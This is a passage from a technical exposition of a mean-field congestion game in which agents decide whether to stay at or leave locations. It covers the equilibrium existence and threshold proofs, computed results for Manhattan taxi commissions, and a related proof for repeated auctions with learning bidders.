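The last rate accounts for both turnover and agents' decisions to leave. Each of the n agents has a clock that rings at rate λ, and after a ring she remains only if she survives and decides to stay, which has probability γξ(z,n). With λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, a group of three loses members at rate 0.15 if all three want to stay and at rate 3 if all three want to leave.

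### Staying as an optimal stopping problem

Let V(z,n) be the total payoff that an agent expects from now on at the moment when her clock rings, including the payoff she is about to collect. Let V_st(z,n) be the future payoff she expects once she has survived and decided to stay. Yang and colleagues relate the two by a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision through the value of the next one:

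V(z,n) = F(z,n) + γ max{V_st(z,n), V_sw}

V_st(z,n) = E[V(z′,n′)],

where (z′,n′) is the state of the location at her next ring. This is an optimal stopping problem. The agent keeps collecting payoffs at her location until she chooses to exchange it for V_sw. She should stay if V_st(z,n) is above V_sw and leave if it is below. If the two are equal, she can do either or randomise.

To calculate V_st, consider whatever happens next at the location. Her own clock may ring, an agent may arrive, the resource may change, or one of the other n−1 agents may depart. The value of staying is the average of the values after these events, weighted by their rates:

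[λ + κ + Σ q(z,y) + d] V_st(z,n) = λV(z,n) + κV_st(z,n+1) + Σ q(z,y)V_st(y,n) + d V_st(z,n−1),

where the sums run over all other resource levels y and d = (n−1)λ(1−γξ(z,n)) is the rate at which the others depart. The factor is n−1 here and n in the table of rates because an agent who has decided to stay cannot leave before her own clock rings again.

These equations do not depend on the past. A deviating agent may use her whole memory, but it does not help her, because z, n and the two constants already determine the probabilities of all future events. In a finite system, by contrast, a burst of arrivals would be evidence about conditions elsewhere.

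### A game among neighbours

In the usual mean-field models, such as those in Light and Weintraub's *Mean Field Equilibrium* (2019), players' random shocks are independent of one another given the past, and no particular rival reacts to what a player does.

In the model of Yang and colleagues, a driver competes with a few others at her location. They see the same resource level and number of agents as she does, and her presence may make them leave. So even with κ and V_sw fixed, the agents at the location still play a game with one another. Yang and colleagues require a symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium of this local game, meaning a common strategy that depends only on the current state and is a best response in every state.

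Suppose four agents share a location that is worth staying at when it holds three agents but not when it holds four. If the other three will leave when their clocks ring, the fourth may be better off staying, because, ignoring newcomers, there is a three-in-four chance that one of them leaves before her clock rings again. If the others will stay, she is better off leaving. When both are true, neither "always leave at four" nor "always stay at four" is a best response to itself, so in equilibrium the agents randomise when there are exactly four. This could not happen if each agent faced a fixed crowd, because her decision would then not depend on who moves first.

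### The conditions for equilibrium

Let p(z,n) be the long-run fraction of time that the location spends in state (z,n) when everyone uses ξ and agents arrive at rate κ. A mean-field equilibrium consists of a strategy ξ, an arrival rate κ and a switching payoff V_sw that satisfy three conditions:

- Best response: ξ is optimal for an agent at the location when all others there use ξ, given κ and V_sw.
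- Switching payoff: V_sw = Σ p(z,n) V_st(z,n+1), where the sum runs over all states.
- Density: Σ n p(z,n) = β.

Under the switching-payoff condition, an agent who leaves one location arrives at another just like it. Because arrivals are Poisson, she finds the new location in state (z,n) with probability p(z,n). Her own arrival raises the count to n+1, so her expected payoff from then on is V_st(z,n+1).

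The density condition ties the arrival rate to the number of agents in the system. In the long run, as many agents must arrive at a location as depart from it. Let s be the fraction of surviving agents' decisions that are decisions to stay. Clocks ring at an average rate of βλ per location, so newcomers arrive at rate βλ(1−γ) to replace agents who have left the system, and agents from other locations arrive at rate βλγ(1−s). The total is

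κ = βλ(1−γs).

The arrival rate therefore lies between βλ(1−γ), when everyone stays, and βλ, when everyone moves.

The best-response condition corresponds to optimality in the general definition at the start, and the other two conditions together correspond to consistency. The only difference is that the best response must also hold when neighbours react.

### Everyone stays, or everyone moves

The two extreme strategies are easy to check by hand. If all agents always stay, agents leave a location only through turnover, each independently at rate λ(1−γ). The number of agents there then behaves like the number of customers in an M/M/∞ queue, which has unlimited servers, so nobody waits. In the long run, this number has a Poisson distribution with mean κ/(λ(1−γ)). The density condition requires this mean to equal β, so κ = βλ(1−γ).

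If all agents always switch, each departs at rate λ. The number present is again Poisson distributed, with mean κ/λ, so κ = βλ.

The two populations look the same at any given moment but change at different speeds. With β = 2, λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, an agent arrives at each location once every ten units of time if everyone stays, and twice per unit of time if everyone switches.

Agents also earn the same in both cases. An agent always shares her location with X others, where X is Poisson with mean β and independent of the resource. She expects E[F(z,1+X)] at each decision, and this amount divided by 1−γ over her lifetime. Suppose that half of the locations have a resource (z = 1), the others have none (z = 0), and agents at a location share the resource equally, so that F(z,n) = z/n. The expected payoff per decision is then

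(1 − e^(−β))/(2β),

which is 0.216 for β = 2, or 4.32 over an average lifetime of 20 decisions. Moving at random brings no gain in itself. What helps an agent is to leave bad places and remain in good ones.

With V_sw = 4.32, both strategies satisfy the conditions on density and the switching payoff, but neither is a best response to itself. In this example, the resource at each location appears and disappears at rate 0.25. When everyone else always switches, an agent who is alone with a resource expects about 0.57 at her next decision if she stays and 0.22 if she moves, so she should stay. When everyone else always stays, an agent who shares a resource with nine others expects about 2.1 over the rest of her life if she never leaves, but 4.3 if she moves once and then stays for good.

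Neither strategy can be an equilibrium for any other payoff function that meets the assumptions. At a very crowded location, payoffs are close to zero and will remain so for several decisions. An agent who stays is only postponing her departure, and she may not survive the delay, so staying is worth at most about γV_sw, which is less than V_sw. This rules out always staying. V_sw is an average of V_st(z,n+1) over all states, so if staying is worth less than V_sw in very crowded states, it must be worth more in some others. An agent should stay in those states, which rules out always switching.

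### Why an equilibrium exists

Yang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for every λ, every density, all positive resource rates and every payoff function that meets the assumptions above. In this equilibrium, agents leave any location that is crowded enough, whatever its resource level.

The proof starts with a guess for a strategy ξ and a switching payoff V_sw. Together, these determine how the population behaves, which strategies are best responses, and what an agent who switches would earn. The guess is an equilibrium if ξ is one of the best responses and V_sw equals the payoff from switching. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that this procedure is well defined and that a fixed-point theorem applies to it.

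First, every strategy and arrival rate must lead to exactly one long-run distribution. This could fail if agents accumulated at a location without limit. Yang and colleagues rule this out by comparing the location with the M/M/∞ queue in which everybody always stays. They construct both processes from the same random events, so that the location never holds more agents than the queue. The queue keeps returning to empty after a finite expected time, so the location does too. A similar comparison with the queue in which everybody always leaves gives a lower bound on the number of agents.

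These comparisons also show that, under any strategy and any arrival rate in the relevant range, the number of agents at a location is stochastically dominated by a Poisson variable with mean β/(1−γ). For β = 2 and γ = 0.95, this mean is 40. The bound is loose, but it prevents probability from shifting to ever larger crowds as the strategy changes. Yang and colleagues use it to show that small changes in the strategy or the arrival rate have only small effects on the long-run distribution.

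The second step finds the arrival rate κ. For a given strategy, the mean number of agents at a location increases strictly and continuously with κ. The two queues bound this mean between κ/λ and κ/(λ(1−γ)), so it is at most β when κ = βλ(1−γ) and at least β when κ = βλ. Exactly one κ in the interval [βλ(1−γ), βλ] therefore makes the mean equal to β. Each strategy thus determines its own arrival rate, and the density condition holds in the rest of the argument.

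The third step bounds the payoffs. An agent can expect at most the largest possible payoff at each decision, which adds up to max F/(1−γ) over a lifetime. The lower bound is harder to obtain. The switching payoff must stay above some positive number, since otherwise leaving a very poor location might be worth nothing. Yang and colleagues derive such a number from the chance that a newcomer finds a location with few agents and collects a positive payoff at her first decision there. The proof only requires this bound to be positive, and it can be very small. In the example with β = 2, γ = 0.95 and equal sharing, it is less than 10⁻¹⁸, although agents who never respond to conditions earn 4.32.

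Fourth, there are infinitely many possible crowd sizes, and fixed-point theorems need a compact set of strategies, roughly one in which every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set. Yang and colleagues show that beyond some number of agents, K_max, leaving is better whatever the others do, because a large crowd takes time to disperse. Even if nobody arrives and everyone else leaves at their first ring, each of the n−1 others is still there at time t with probability e^(−λt), so about √(n−1) of them remain at time log(n−1)/(2λ). With 10,000 others, about 100 remain after 4.6 average waiting times. An agent who stayed would therefore go through several decisions with almost no payoff, and would wait even longer in a larger crowd.

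It is therefore enough to consider strategies that always leave when n is K_max or more. Each is described by finitely many probabilities, and together they form a compact, convex set. K_max itself has no practical meaning, because in the same example the formula gives a number with more than 10⁴⁰ digits.

The last step is to show that the procedure has a fixed point. The procedure maps a guess (ξ, V_sw) to the set of best responses to ξ, together with the switching payoff that the guess implies. There may be several best responses, since an agent who is indifferent in some state can stay with any probability. The set is never empty, and a mixture of two best responses is again a best response. Yang and colleagues also show that if a sequence of guesses and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the guesses. Under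 these conditions, the Fan–Glicksberg theorem guarantees a fixed point, a guess that is among its own outputs under the procedure. This theorem extends Kakutani's older one to infinite-dimensional spaces, but Kakutani's would also be enough here because finitely many numbers describe each strategy.

Almost every step uses turnover. With immortal agents who discount the future by γ, the bound on crowding would no longer hold. If these agents always stayed where they were, every initial arrangement would last forever, whereas with turnover each strategy has a single long-run distribution.

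Yang and colleagues state, without giving the details, that the same proof covers locations of several types with minor changes. For example, a city might have residential and business districts with different patterns of demand. Drivers could choose which type of district to go to, but they would still be assigned a random district of that type.

### Thresholds when crowding hurts

The existence theorem allows a strategy to assign any probability of staying to each state, so an equilibrium could be complicated, especially if agents like some company. For example, a participant in an online forum might leave when there are too few others as well as when there are too many.

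The rule becomes much simpler if F(z,n) never rises with n, as when agents share a resource equally. Yang and colleagues prove that the value of staying, V_st(z,n), then never rises with n either. The value of leaving, V_sw, does not depend on n, so if staying is worse than leaving at one crowd size, it is also worse at every larger one. Each resource level therefore has a threshold crowd size below which an agent should stay and above which she should leave.

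To prove that V_st never rises, we have to account for the neighbours' reactions, because a larger crowd might induce so many agents to leave that the location soon becomes emptier than it would otherwise have been. We can show that this doesn't happen on average by comparing two copies of the location that have the same resource level at every moment. One copy starts with four agents and the other with five. Arrivals and departures in the two copies are independent until their numbers of agents coincide, and identical from then on. The numbers change by one at a time, and two independent changes never happen at the same instant, so the more crowded copy cannot become the emptier one without their numbers first coinciding, after which they stay equal. The copy that started with five agents therefore always has at least as many as the other.

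The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of payoffs an agent has yet to collect. An agent with one payoff to come is at least as well off in the emptier copy, because F never rises with n. Suppose the same holds for an agent with k payoffs to come. An agent with k+1 payoffs to come will have no more agents around her at her next decision in the emptier copy than in the fuller one, and will collect at least as large a payoff. She then chooses between a continuation that is at least as good and the same V_sw, so the result holds for her too. In the limit, it also holds for an agent whose number of decisions has no fixed bound. The argument works for any strategy of the other agents, even one that makes them leave small groups and stay in large ones.

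A threshold strategy in this model assigns a number x to each resource level. An agent stays if n is below the whole part of x, leaves if n is above it, and stays with probability equal to the fractional part of x if n equals the whole part. With x = 4.3, for example, she stays when there are three agents or fewer, stays with probability 0.3 when there are four, and leaves when there are five or more. The fractional part lets agents randomise, which the local game may require.

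With two resource levels, four numbers fully describe the equilibrium: two thresholds, the arrival rate and the switching payoff. A computer can search for these numbers directly.

The theorem establishes that a threshold equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out equilibria of other forms. If V_st(z,n) equals V_sw for several consecutive crowd sizes, an agent is indifferent between staying and switching at those sizes and may follow some other pattern there. This cannot happen with equal sharing, F = z/n. In that case, two copies of a location with different numbers of agents have some chance of still having different numbers, with a resource present, at the agent's next decision. V_st therefore strictly decreases with n, and every equilibrium uses thresholds.

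Yang and colleagues presented an earlier version of the model at the World Wide Web Conference in Montreal in April 2016. The 2018 version defines equilibrium without restricting how agents respond to the current state, so the threshold rule for equilibrium behaviour when crowding hurts is a result rather than an assumption.

The existence proof described above covers the general theorem. Yang and colleagues state that minor modifications of the argument suffice for the threshold theorem, but they omit the details. One modification needed is to apply the fixed-point argument to the thresholds themselves, which form a convex set because the average of two thresholds is always a threshold. The set of threshold rules need not be convex, since averaging two rules state by state may not give a threshold rule.

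### Is the equilibrium unique?

A fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but Yang and colleagues have not shown that it is unique, and they expect uniqueness to fail for some payoff functions. If agents benefit from company, staying may be worthwhile when the others stay but not when they leave, so staying together and leaving together could both be equilibria.

When crowding only hurts, this source of multiplicity disappears. If other agents leave a location more readily, staying there becomes more attractive, which works against self-reinforcing patterns. But when all agents change strategy, the arrival rate and the switching payoff change too. For example, if everyone left locations without a resource sooner, locations with a resource would fill up, and the value of moving could rise or fall. Each threshold would then have to adjust to both the new value of moving and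 the other threshold. Nobody has ruled out that two different combinations could both be equilibria.

Uniqueness theorems for other mean-field games do not settle whether the equilibrium is unique here. Light and Weintraub prove one for a broad class of discrete-time games. Apart from technical conditions, it requires that a player be more likely to reach a high state if her own current state is high, and less likely if the other players' states are high. This is natural for firms investing in quality, since they invest less when their competitors are strong. But the theorem also assumes that the players' states are independent given the past. This assumption fails here because two drivers in the same neighbourhood share a state, which changes for both when one of them leaves.

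Even in a simpler setting, where each player has her own state and chooses between two actions, uniqueness requires stronger assumptions than existence. *Binary Mean Field Stochastic Games* (2021) shows that a stationary equilibrium with threshold policies exists under general assumptions, but it analyzes uniqueness only for costs that are the product of a function of the player's own state and a function of the population average.

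For their own model, Yang and colleagues conjecture that the equilibrium is unique if there are two resource levels and the payoff never rises with n. Extensive numerical tests support the conjecture, but they have not proved it. Their computed results for taxis and other examples all fall under this case. If the conjecture is false, those results describe whichever equilibrium the search algorithm found, and an apparent effect of changing the parameters might really be a jump from one equilibrium to another.

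## What the computed equilibria show, with Manhattan taxis as an example

In the equilibria that Yang and colleagues computed, agents gather at locations that have a resource, especially when resource levels change slowly. Gathering raises the total payoff if larger groups earn more together and lowers it if they earn less. In the Manhattan taxi example, a higher commission moves money from drivers to the platform and leaves total revenue almost unchanged, a result that follows largely from the model's assumptions.

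### Searching for an equilibrium

With two resource levels, the program looks for two thresholds and a switching payoff that reproduce themselves. It starts from a guess for these three numbers and tests it in four steps:

1. It caps the number of agents at a location at 199. This leaves 400 states, so for any thresholds and arrival rate it can find the long-run distribution by solving 400 linear equations.
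2. It finds the arrival rate by binary search, halving the interval from βλ(1−γ) to βλ until the mean number of agents at a location is within 10⁻⁶ of the density β.
3. It calculates the value of staying in each state by value iteration. This means inserting trial values into the Bellman equation, taking the result as the next trial values, and repeating until they are within 10⁻⁴ of the solution.
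4. It works out the best thresholds and the payoff from switching that these values imply, and compares them with the guess. The residual is the difference between the two switching payoffs plus the distance from the guessed thresholds to the nearest optimal ones.

The residual is zero at an equilibrium. The program reduces it by adjusting the guess with the Nelder–Mead method, a standard search procedure that needs no derivatives. Because this search can get stuck at a local minimum, Yang and colleagues run it from many starting points, and add more if the smallest residual is still above 10⁻⁸. This does not guarantee success, but the final residual was below 10⁻¹⁰ in every experiment on resource change and density. The residual measures how well the answer solves the approximate problem, and does not include the errors from the cap or from stopping the value iteration. The program reports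 one equilibrium, which is the only one if the uniqueness conjecture holds.

A simple accounting identity provides a check on such results. Newcomers appear at each location at rate βλ(1−γ), and each expects to earn V_sw over her lifetime, because she lands at a random location just like an agent who switches. In the long run, the total payoff per location and unit of time is therefore

W = βλ(1−γ)V_sw.

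The results below are from the 2018 paper, which presents them as charts. Yang and colleagues also list switching payoffs and thresholds in their 2016 version, but these came from a coarser grid search and are not reliable. For example, if λ = 1, agents share a resource of 1 equally, and half of the locations have a resource at any time, then W cannot exceed 1/2. For β = 20 and γ = 0.95, V_sw cannot exceed 0.5 either, but the switching payoffs listed for this case are between 0.93 and 1.98.

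### When resources change faster

In the experiments, a location is either rich (z = 1) or poor (z = 0), and it changes from one to the other at rate μ in both directions. The survival probability is 0.95. Agents decide at rate λ = 1, which loses no generality because only the ratio of μ to λ matters. The payoff is

F(z,n) = z/n^α, with α = 0.5, 1 or 1.5.

A group of n agents at a rich location earns n^(1−α) in total. This total grows with n for α = 0.5, stays constant for α = 1 and shrinks for α = 1.5, but each agent earns less in a larger group in all three cases.

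Yang and colleagues first fix the density at β = 20 and vary μ. When μ is small, the threshold is far higher at rich locations than at poor ones, so agents put up with a large crowd to keep a resource that will last. As μ increases, the two thresholds move closer together, because an agent can predict her next payoff less well from the current level. The probability that a rich location is also rich at her next decision is (1+μ)/(1+2μ), which is 92% for μ = 0.1, 67% for μ = 1 and 52% for μ = 10. Agents also leave at smaller crowd sizes when α is higher, because crowding then reduces their payoff more.

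Faster change lowers the total payoff per location for α = 0.5, raises it for α = 1.5 and makes little difference for α = 1. To see why, suppose that an agent moves from a poor location to a rich one, which then holds n agents. She earns n^(−α) there, but the others earn less than before, so the total rises by only about

(1−α)n^(−α).

An agent at a location adds half of what she earns to the total if α = 0.5 and nothing if α = 1. If α = 1.5, she lowers the total, because she reduces the others' earnings by more than she earns. When conditions change slowly, agents have time to find rich locations and a reason to stay, so they concentrate there. For α = 1.5, the total would be highest with one agent at each rich location and the rest at poor ones, but the agents at poor locations would not stay there.

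Turnover limits this concentration. The experiments do not vary the survival probability γ, but its effect is easy to calculate if the resource changes slowly enough to ignore. Suppose agents leave a poor location at their first decision and stay at a rich one for the rest of their lives. If agents arrive at every location at rate κ, a poor location holds κ agents on average and a rich one κ/(1−γ). For γ = 0.95 and an overall average of 20 agents per location, this gives about 2 agents at poor locations and 38 at rich ones. For γ = 0.5 the numbers are 13 and 27, because newcomers land at random and have less time to find a better location.

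| Average number at rich and poor locations | Total payoff per location, α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 and 2 (slow change, γ = 0.95) | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.081 |
| 27 and 13 (slow change, γ = 0.5) | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.097 |
| 20 and 20 (even spread) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.112 |

These totals leave out random variation around the averages. In this calculation, shorter lifetimes and faster resource change shift the total in the same direction because both spread agents more evenly.

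A static model would miss the effect of μ and predict the same crowds and payoffs for every value of μ. The only information it uses about the resource is the fraction of locations that are rich at any moment, which is always half. In the dynamic model, the number of agents at a rich location depends on how long it has been rich, because agents need time to find it. They also need time to leave after the resource has gone.

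### When there are more agents

In the second set of experiments, Yang and colleagues fix μ at 0.25 and vary the density β. The gap between the two thresholds widens as β increases. An agent who leaves will meet more competitors wherever she goes, so switching is worth less and she tolerates a larger crowd at a rich location.

The total payoff per location rises with density for α = 0.5, falls for α = 1.5 and is nearly constant for α = 1. The payoff per agent falls in all three cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the different trends in the total to the widening gap between the thresholds, which concentrates agents at rich locations. But adding agents would produce the same pattern even if their distribution across locations did not change. If agents were always spread evenly, four times as many would double the total for α = 0.5 and halve it for α = 1.5. The experiments do not separate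 the two effects. For α = 1 neither matters much, because a rich location yields the same total payoff with one agent as with forty.

### Taxis in Manhattan

Yang and colleagues then use the model to ask what happens to revenue when a ride-hailing platform raises its commission. The agents are drivers, who decide at the end of each day whether to work in the same part of Manhattan the next day. A region with n drivers brings in revenue of √n · f(z), where f(z) depends on demand, and the drivers share what remains after the platform takes a fraction c(z). Each driver's pay is therefore

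F(z,n) = (1 − c(z)) f(z)/√n,

which corresponds to α = 0.5. The idea is that more drivers allow more trips but compete with one another for them.

Some of the inputs come from data, mainly New York's yellow cab records, and others are the researchers' own choices.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | 12 | Diameter roughly equal to the average taxi trip |
| Drivers per region (β) | 400 | Estimate of 4,800 active drivers |
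| Average length of a spell of typical demand | 3.86 days | Weather records, with dry days as a proxy |
| Average length of a spell of high demand | 1.93 days | Weather records, with rainy days as a proxy |
| f at typical demand | $12,000 per hour | Fares on dry days |
| f at high demand | 20% higher | Assumption |
| Effect of crowding (α) | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Decisions | One per day | Assumption |
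| Survival probability (γ) | 0.995, or 200 days on average | Assumption |

Rain is a questionable proxy because it usually falls on all of Manhattan at once, whereas demand in the model varies independently between regions. If demand rose everywhere together, drivers would gain nothing by moving. The weather data therefore give only a guess at how long a local surge lasts, such as one caused by an event.

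The assumed 20% is close to the increase in Uber and Lyft rides when it rains. Brodeur and Nield (2018), in *An empirical analysis of taxi, Lyft and Uber rides*, found about 22% more Uber rides and 19% more Lyft rides per hour when it rained, but only 5% more taxi rides. Payments may rise by more than the number of rides, since ride-hailing fares go up with demand. Brodeur and Nield take the difference between taxis and the two platforms as a sign that higher fares increase the supply of rides. The model has no such response, because the number of drivers is fixed.

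The pay formula also leaves out the time drivers need to reach customers. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) includes this time and finds that several equilibria can exist, some of them inefficient because drivers pursue distant requests.

The dollar amounts in the results are too high. Riders in a region pay an average total of $12,000 per hour, but the model multiplies this figure by √n, which is 20 for 400 drivers. Total revenue in the model therefore comes to about $3.07 million per hour, or $640 per driver. This does not affect the percentage changes, because multiplying f by a constant changes all revenues in the same proportion.

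### What a higher commission does

Yang and colleagues compare four changes with a commission of 15% at all times:

| Commission at typical demand | Commission at high demand | Drivers' revenue | Platform's revenue | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 17.5% | −2.94% | +16.66% | 0.00% |
| 15% | 20% | −2.36% | +13.20% | −0.02% |
| 20% | 15% | −3.49% | +19.46% | −0.04% |
| 20% | 20% | −5.88% | +33.32% | 0.00% |

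The first and last rows require no equilibrium computation. Raising the commission from 15% to 20% everywhere multiplies a driver's pay by 0.80/0.85 whether she stays or moves, so the better choice is the same as before and drivers do not change their behaviour. Their earnings fall by 5.88%, the platform's commission revenue rises by a third, and the total stays the same.

Behaviour changes only in the other two rows. We can infer from them that high-demand regions bring in 39.7% of total revenue when the commission is higher there, and 41.4% when it is higher at typical demand. With 400 drivers in every region, the share would be 37.5%. Drivers therefore move towards high demand, and the commission affects how many.

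This hardly affects total revenue, because the location of drivers matters little under these assumptions. High demand is only 20% above typical demand, and a third of the regions have it at any time. Even the best allocation of the 4,800 drivers would bring in just 0.4% more than an even spread.

The assumption α = 0.5 may also explain why both selective increases slightly reduce the total. An additional driver in a region adds about half of f(z)/√n to total revenue. Under a uniform commission, her pay is proportional to this amount, so she has an incentive to work where she adds most. If the commission rises or falls with demand, her pay is no longer proportional to what she adds.

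The model's most important omission for a platform is that drivers cannot quit in response to lower pay. Each driver leaves with probability 0.5% per day regardless of her earnings, and a new driver always takes her place. If lower pay made some drivers quit, total revenue would fall and the platform would gain less than a third. The model could represent this only if turnover or the density depended on pay.

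Yang and colleagues did not simulate a finite system in any of these studies. The percentages are for a city with infinitely many regions and an average of 400 drivers in each, whereas they divide Manhattan into twelve regions.

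## From infinitely many locations to finitely many: the missing proof and the one for auctions

In 2018 Yang and colleagues left open whether the thresholds they computed are nearly optimal in a city with finitely many neighbourhoods. Positive results exist for many other games, although *On Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) still treats the relation between mean-field and finite equilibria as a central theoretical question. One of these results concerns repeated auctions with the same kind of turnover, in which bidders stay for a random time and newcomers then replace them. The gain from deviating vanishes as the number of bidders grows, though the proof gives no rate. The proof relies on bidders almost never being affected by their own earlier actions. Agents moving among a thousand locations would also rarely be affected by theirs, but drivers in the twelve regions of Manhattan would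 be affected all the time.

### What a proof for moving agents would have to show

Suppose all N = βK agents in the finite game use the mean-field thresholds. The open question is whether exploitability tends to zero as K grows with β fixed. A deviating agent may use everything she remembers about the places she has visited.

Her memory could help her, as it could not in the limiting model, because the value of moving now goes up and down. Even the crowd around her is informative, because the total number of agents is fixed. If her location holds n agents, the others hold (N−n)/(K−1) on average, which differs from β by

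(β−n)/(K−1).

With 12 regions and an average of 400 drivers per region, a driver in a region with 500 can work out that the other regions average 391. If pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of drivers in a region, moving is about 1.2% more attractive than the mean-field strategy assumes. With a thousand regions, the others would average 399.9, and the difference would not matter.

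Correlation between locations is harder to handle, and Yang and colleagues name it as the main obstacle. Each move links two locations, and its effects can spread. An agent's arrival may push her new location over its threshold, so that someone there leaves for a third location, and so on. A proof would have to show that these correlations vanish as the system grows, a property called propagation of chaos.

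### Auctions in which bidders learn and leave

Yang and colleagues point to a few models for which such a result has been proved. One is the auction model in Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan's *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning* (2014). Its bidders face a similar difficulty, since each competes with a few others whose behaviour depends on whom they met before. The model is not a congestion game, however, because the number of rivals in an auction never changes.

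The main example is advertising on search engines, where the good for sale is a click. An advertiser does not know at first how often a click leads to a sale, and she finds out only by winning clicks and paying for them. In the model, each bidder has a fixed valuation v between 0 and 1 that she cannot observe. Each copy of the good that she wins is worth 1 to her with probability v and nothing otherwise. Her belief about v is a beta distribution, which two numbers s₁ and s₂ describe. A success adds 1 to s₁ and a failure adds 1 to s₂, so her estimate of v is

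μ(s) = s₁/(s₁+s₂).

If she loses an auction, she learns nothing about v.

In each auction, a fixed number d of the n bidders in the market compete. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Auctions happen at random times, and more often as the market grows, so that each bidder enters one per unit of time on average. After an auction, each participant stays in the market with survival probability γ. If she leaves, a newcomer with a new valuation and a new belief replaces her.

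### The estimate plus a premium for learning

In the mean-field equilibrium, a bidder treats her rivals' bids as independent draws from a fixed distribution g. Consistency requires that g be the distribution of bids that results when everyone responds optimally to it. Let q(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins, p(b) the expected payment, and V(s) the total payoff that a bidder with belief s expects from now on. Let W(s) be the same total after one more observation:

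W(s) = μ(s)V(s₁+1, s₂) + (1−μ(s))V(s₁, s₂+1).

The Bellman equation is then

V(s) = max over b of {q(b)[μ(s) + γW(s)] + γ(1−q(b))V(s) − p(b)}.

If we collect the terms that contain q(b), it becomes

(1−γ)V(s) = max over b of {q(b)ξ(s) − p(b)},

where ξ(s) = μ(s) + γ[W(s) − V(s)].

The right-hand side is the problem of a bidder in a single second-price auction who values the good at ξ(s). Such a bidder does best to bid her value, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. The optimal bid is therefore ξ(s), which Iyer and colleagues call the conjoint valuation. It is her current estimate plus a nonnegative premium for what she would learn by winning.

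A small example shows how large the premium might be. Suppose a bidder starts with s₁ = s₂ = 1, so that every v is equally likely, and faces one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She will enter one more auction after this one. A bidder with estimate μ expects to earn μ²/2 in her last auction. If she loses now, her estimate stays at 1/2 and she expects to earn 1/8. If she wins, her estimate moves to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, and she expects to earn 5/36. The difference is 1/72, so she bids 0.514 instead of 0.5. With two more auctions to come, the premium rises to 0.024, because she can use the same observation more than once.

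The proof that an equilibrium exists uses turnover twice. A bidder's state resets with probability 1−γ after each auction, regardless of its history, so every strategy leads to a single long-run distribution of valuations and beliefs. Turnover also makes very precise beliefs rare, since few bidders stay long enough to form them. Iyer and colleagues use this to show that bids cannot bunch too closely around any value, which provides the compactness needed for a fixed-point theorem.

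Some other kinds of belief may require faster turnover. If the valuation can only be θ or 1−θ, with θ below one half, the existence result assumes that

γ < θ/(1−θ)².

For θ = 0.4, every survival probability meets this condition. For θ = 0.3, the condition holds only if the mean lifetime is less than about 2.6 auctions. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

Iyer and colleagues also use the equilibrium to compare auction rules in the infinite market. They prove, under some conditions, that first-price, second-price and other standard auctions bring in the same expected revenue, even though the format could have affected how much bidders want to learn. A minimum price does affect learning, since it makes trying the good more expensive. In their computations, a minimum price can benefit an auctioneer who accounts for bidders' learning as much as 15–30% more than one who ignores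 it.

### Why a bidder's influence rarely returns to her

For the finite market, Iyer and colleagues prove that if everyone else uses ξ, the most the remaining bidder can gain by deviating tends to zero as n grows. A stronger version covers a bidder who has used ξ and stayed in the market until some time t. For every ε > 0, the probability that she could gain more than ε by changing her strategy from t onwards tends to zero, and so does her expected gain. The new strategy may depend on her whole history and may differ for each n. The theorem assumes that ξ and g form a mean-field equilibrium, that all other bidders keep using ξ, and that t stays fixed as n grows.

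The proof first sets aside payoffs from the distant future, which hardly matter because the bidder will probably have left by then. With γ = 0.95, she has less than a 1% chance of surviving 90 auctions, so it is enough to show that her next 90 or so look like auctions in the infinite market.

A rival's bid in one of these auctions depends on his belief, which depends on which auctions he has won. Whether he won them depended on what his rivals in those auctions believed at the time, and so on back to earlier auctions. The bidders who could have influenced him, directly or through others, form a tree. Its typical size depends on how much time has passed and on the number of bidders per auction, but it does not grow with n. In a large enough market, the trees of two rivals therefore almost never share a member, and our bidder almost never appears in either.

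When the trees are separate, the rivals' valuations and beliefs are nearly independent draws from the mean-field distribution, and our bidder's past actions have not affected them. She then faces the same decision problem as in the infinite market, where no strategy is better than ξ. She can gain at most a constant multiple of ε, from the payoffs beyond the cut-off.

The version for later times needs an extra precaution because a bidder who wins an auction denies her rivals an observation, which changes how they bid later. If she met them again, or met someone they had influenced, she might profit from what she knows. The proof therefore also sets aside the cases in which people she met before t have had contact with people she meets afterwards. These cases too become rare as n grows.

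### Why the proof gives no useful rate

Both theorems describe a limit and give no rate. A rough count suggests that counting overlaps between trees could not give a useful one. Going back in time, each member of a tree enters one auction per unit of time. With probability 1−γ the member took over from a departing bidder just after that auction, and the branch ends there. Otherwise the other d−1 bidders in the auction join the tree. The average size after tracing back for a time t is therefore

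e^((γd−1)t),

as long as the tree remains small compared with the market. With two bidders per auction and γ = 0.95, this is about 8,000 after 10 units of time and 66 million after 20, which is only one mean lifetime. Two trees of that size will stay apart only in a market that is far larger still. Trees stop growing on average if γd is at most 1, which for two bidders means a mean lifetime of at most two auctions.

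This count gives every contact full weight. But an auction that someone lost long ago may barely change what a rival of a rival bids today, so the true error could be much smaller. Proving this would require showing that influence fades faster than the tree grows, and explicit error bounds depend on such arguments.

### Applying the idea to moving agents

The following argument is only a heuristic. The number of agents at a location depends on who has moved there, and when each of them moved depended on conditions at the location she left. Tracing these dependencies back produces a tree of locations. If K is large enough, two such trees are unlikely to overlap over a fixed period. The auction argument therefore suggests that the threshold strategy is nearly optimal in a large finite system.

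Turnover prunes these trees, because the arrival of a newcomer carries no information about conditions elsewhere. If surviving agents decide to stay with overall frequency s, newcomers make up a fraction

(1−γ)/(1−γs)

of all arrivals at a location. This is about a third for γ = 0.95 and s = 0.9.

Locations nevertheless pose a problem that auctions do not. An auction is over as soon as someone has won it, but a location persists. An agent who returns may find what is left of a crowd that she helped to form or disperse. To see how often this could happen, suppose she makes m visits to locations chosen at random. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs of visits, and the two visits in a pair are to the same location with probability of about 1/K. The expected number of repeated pairs is therefore about

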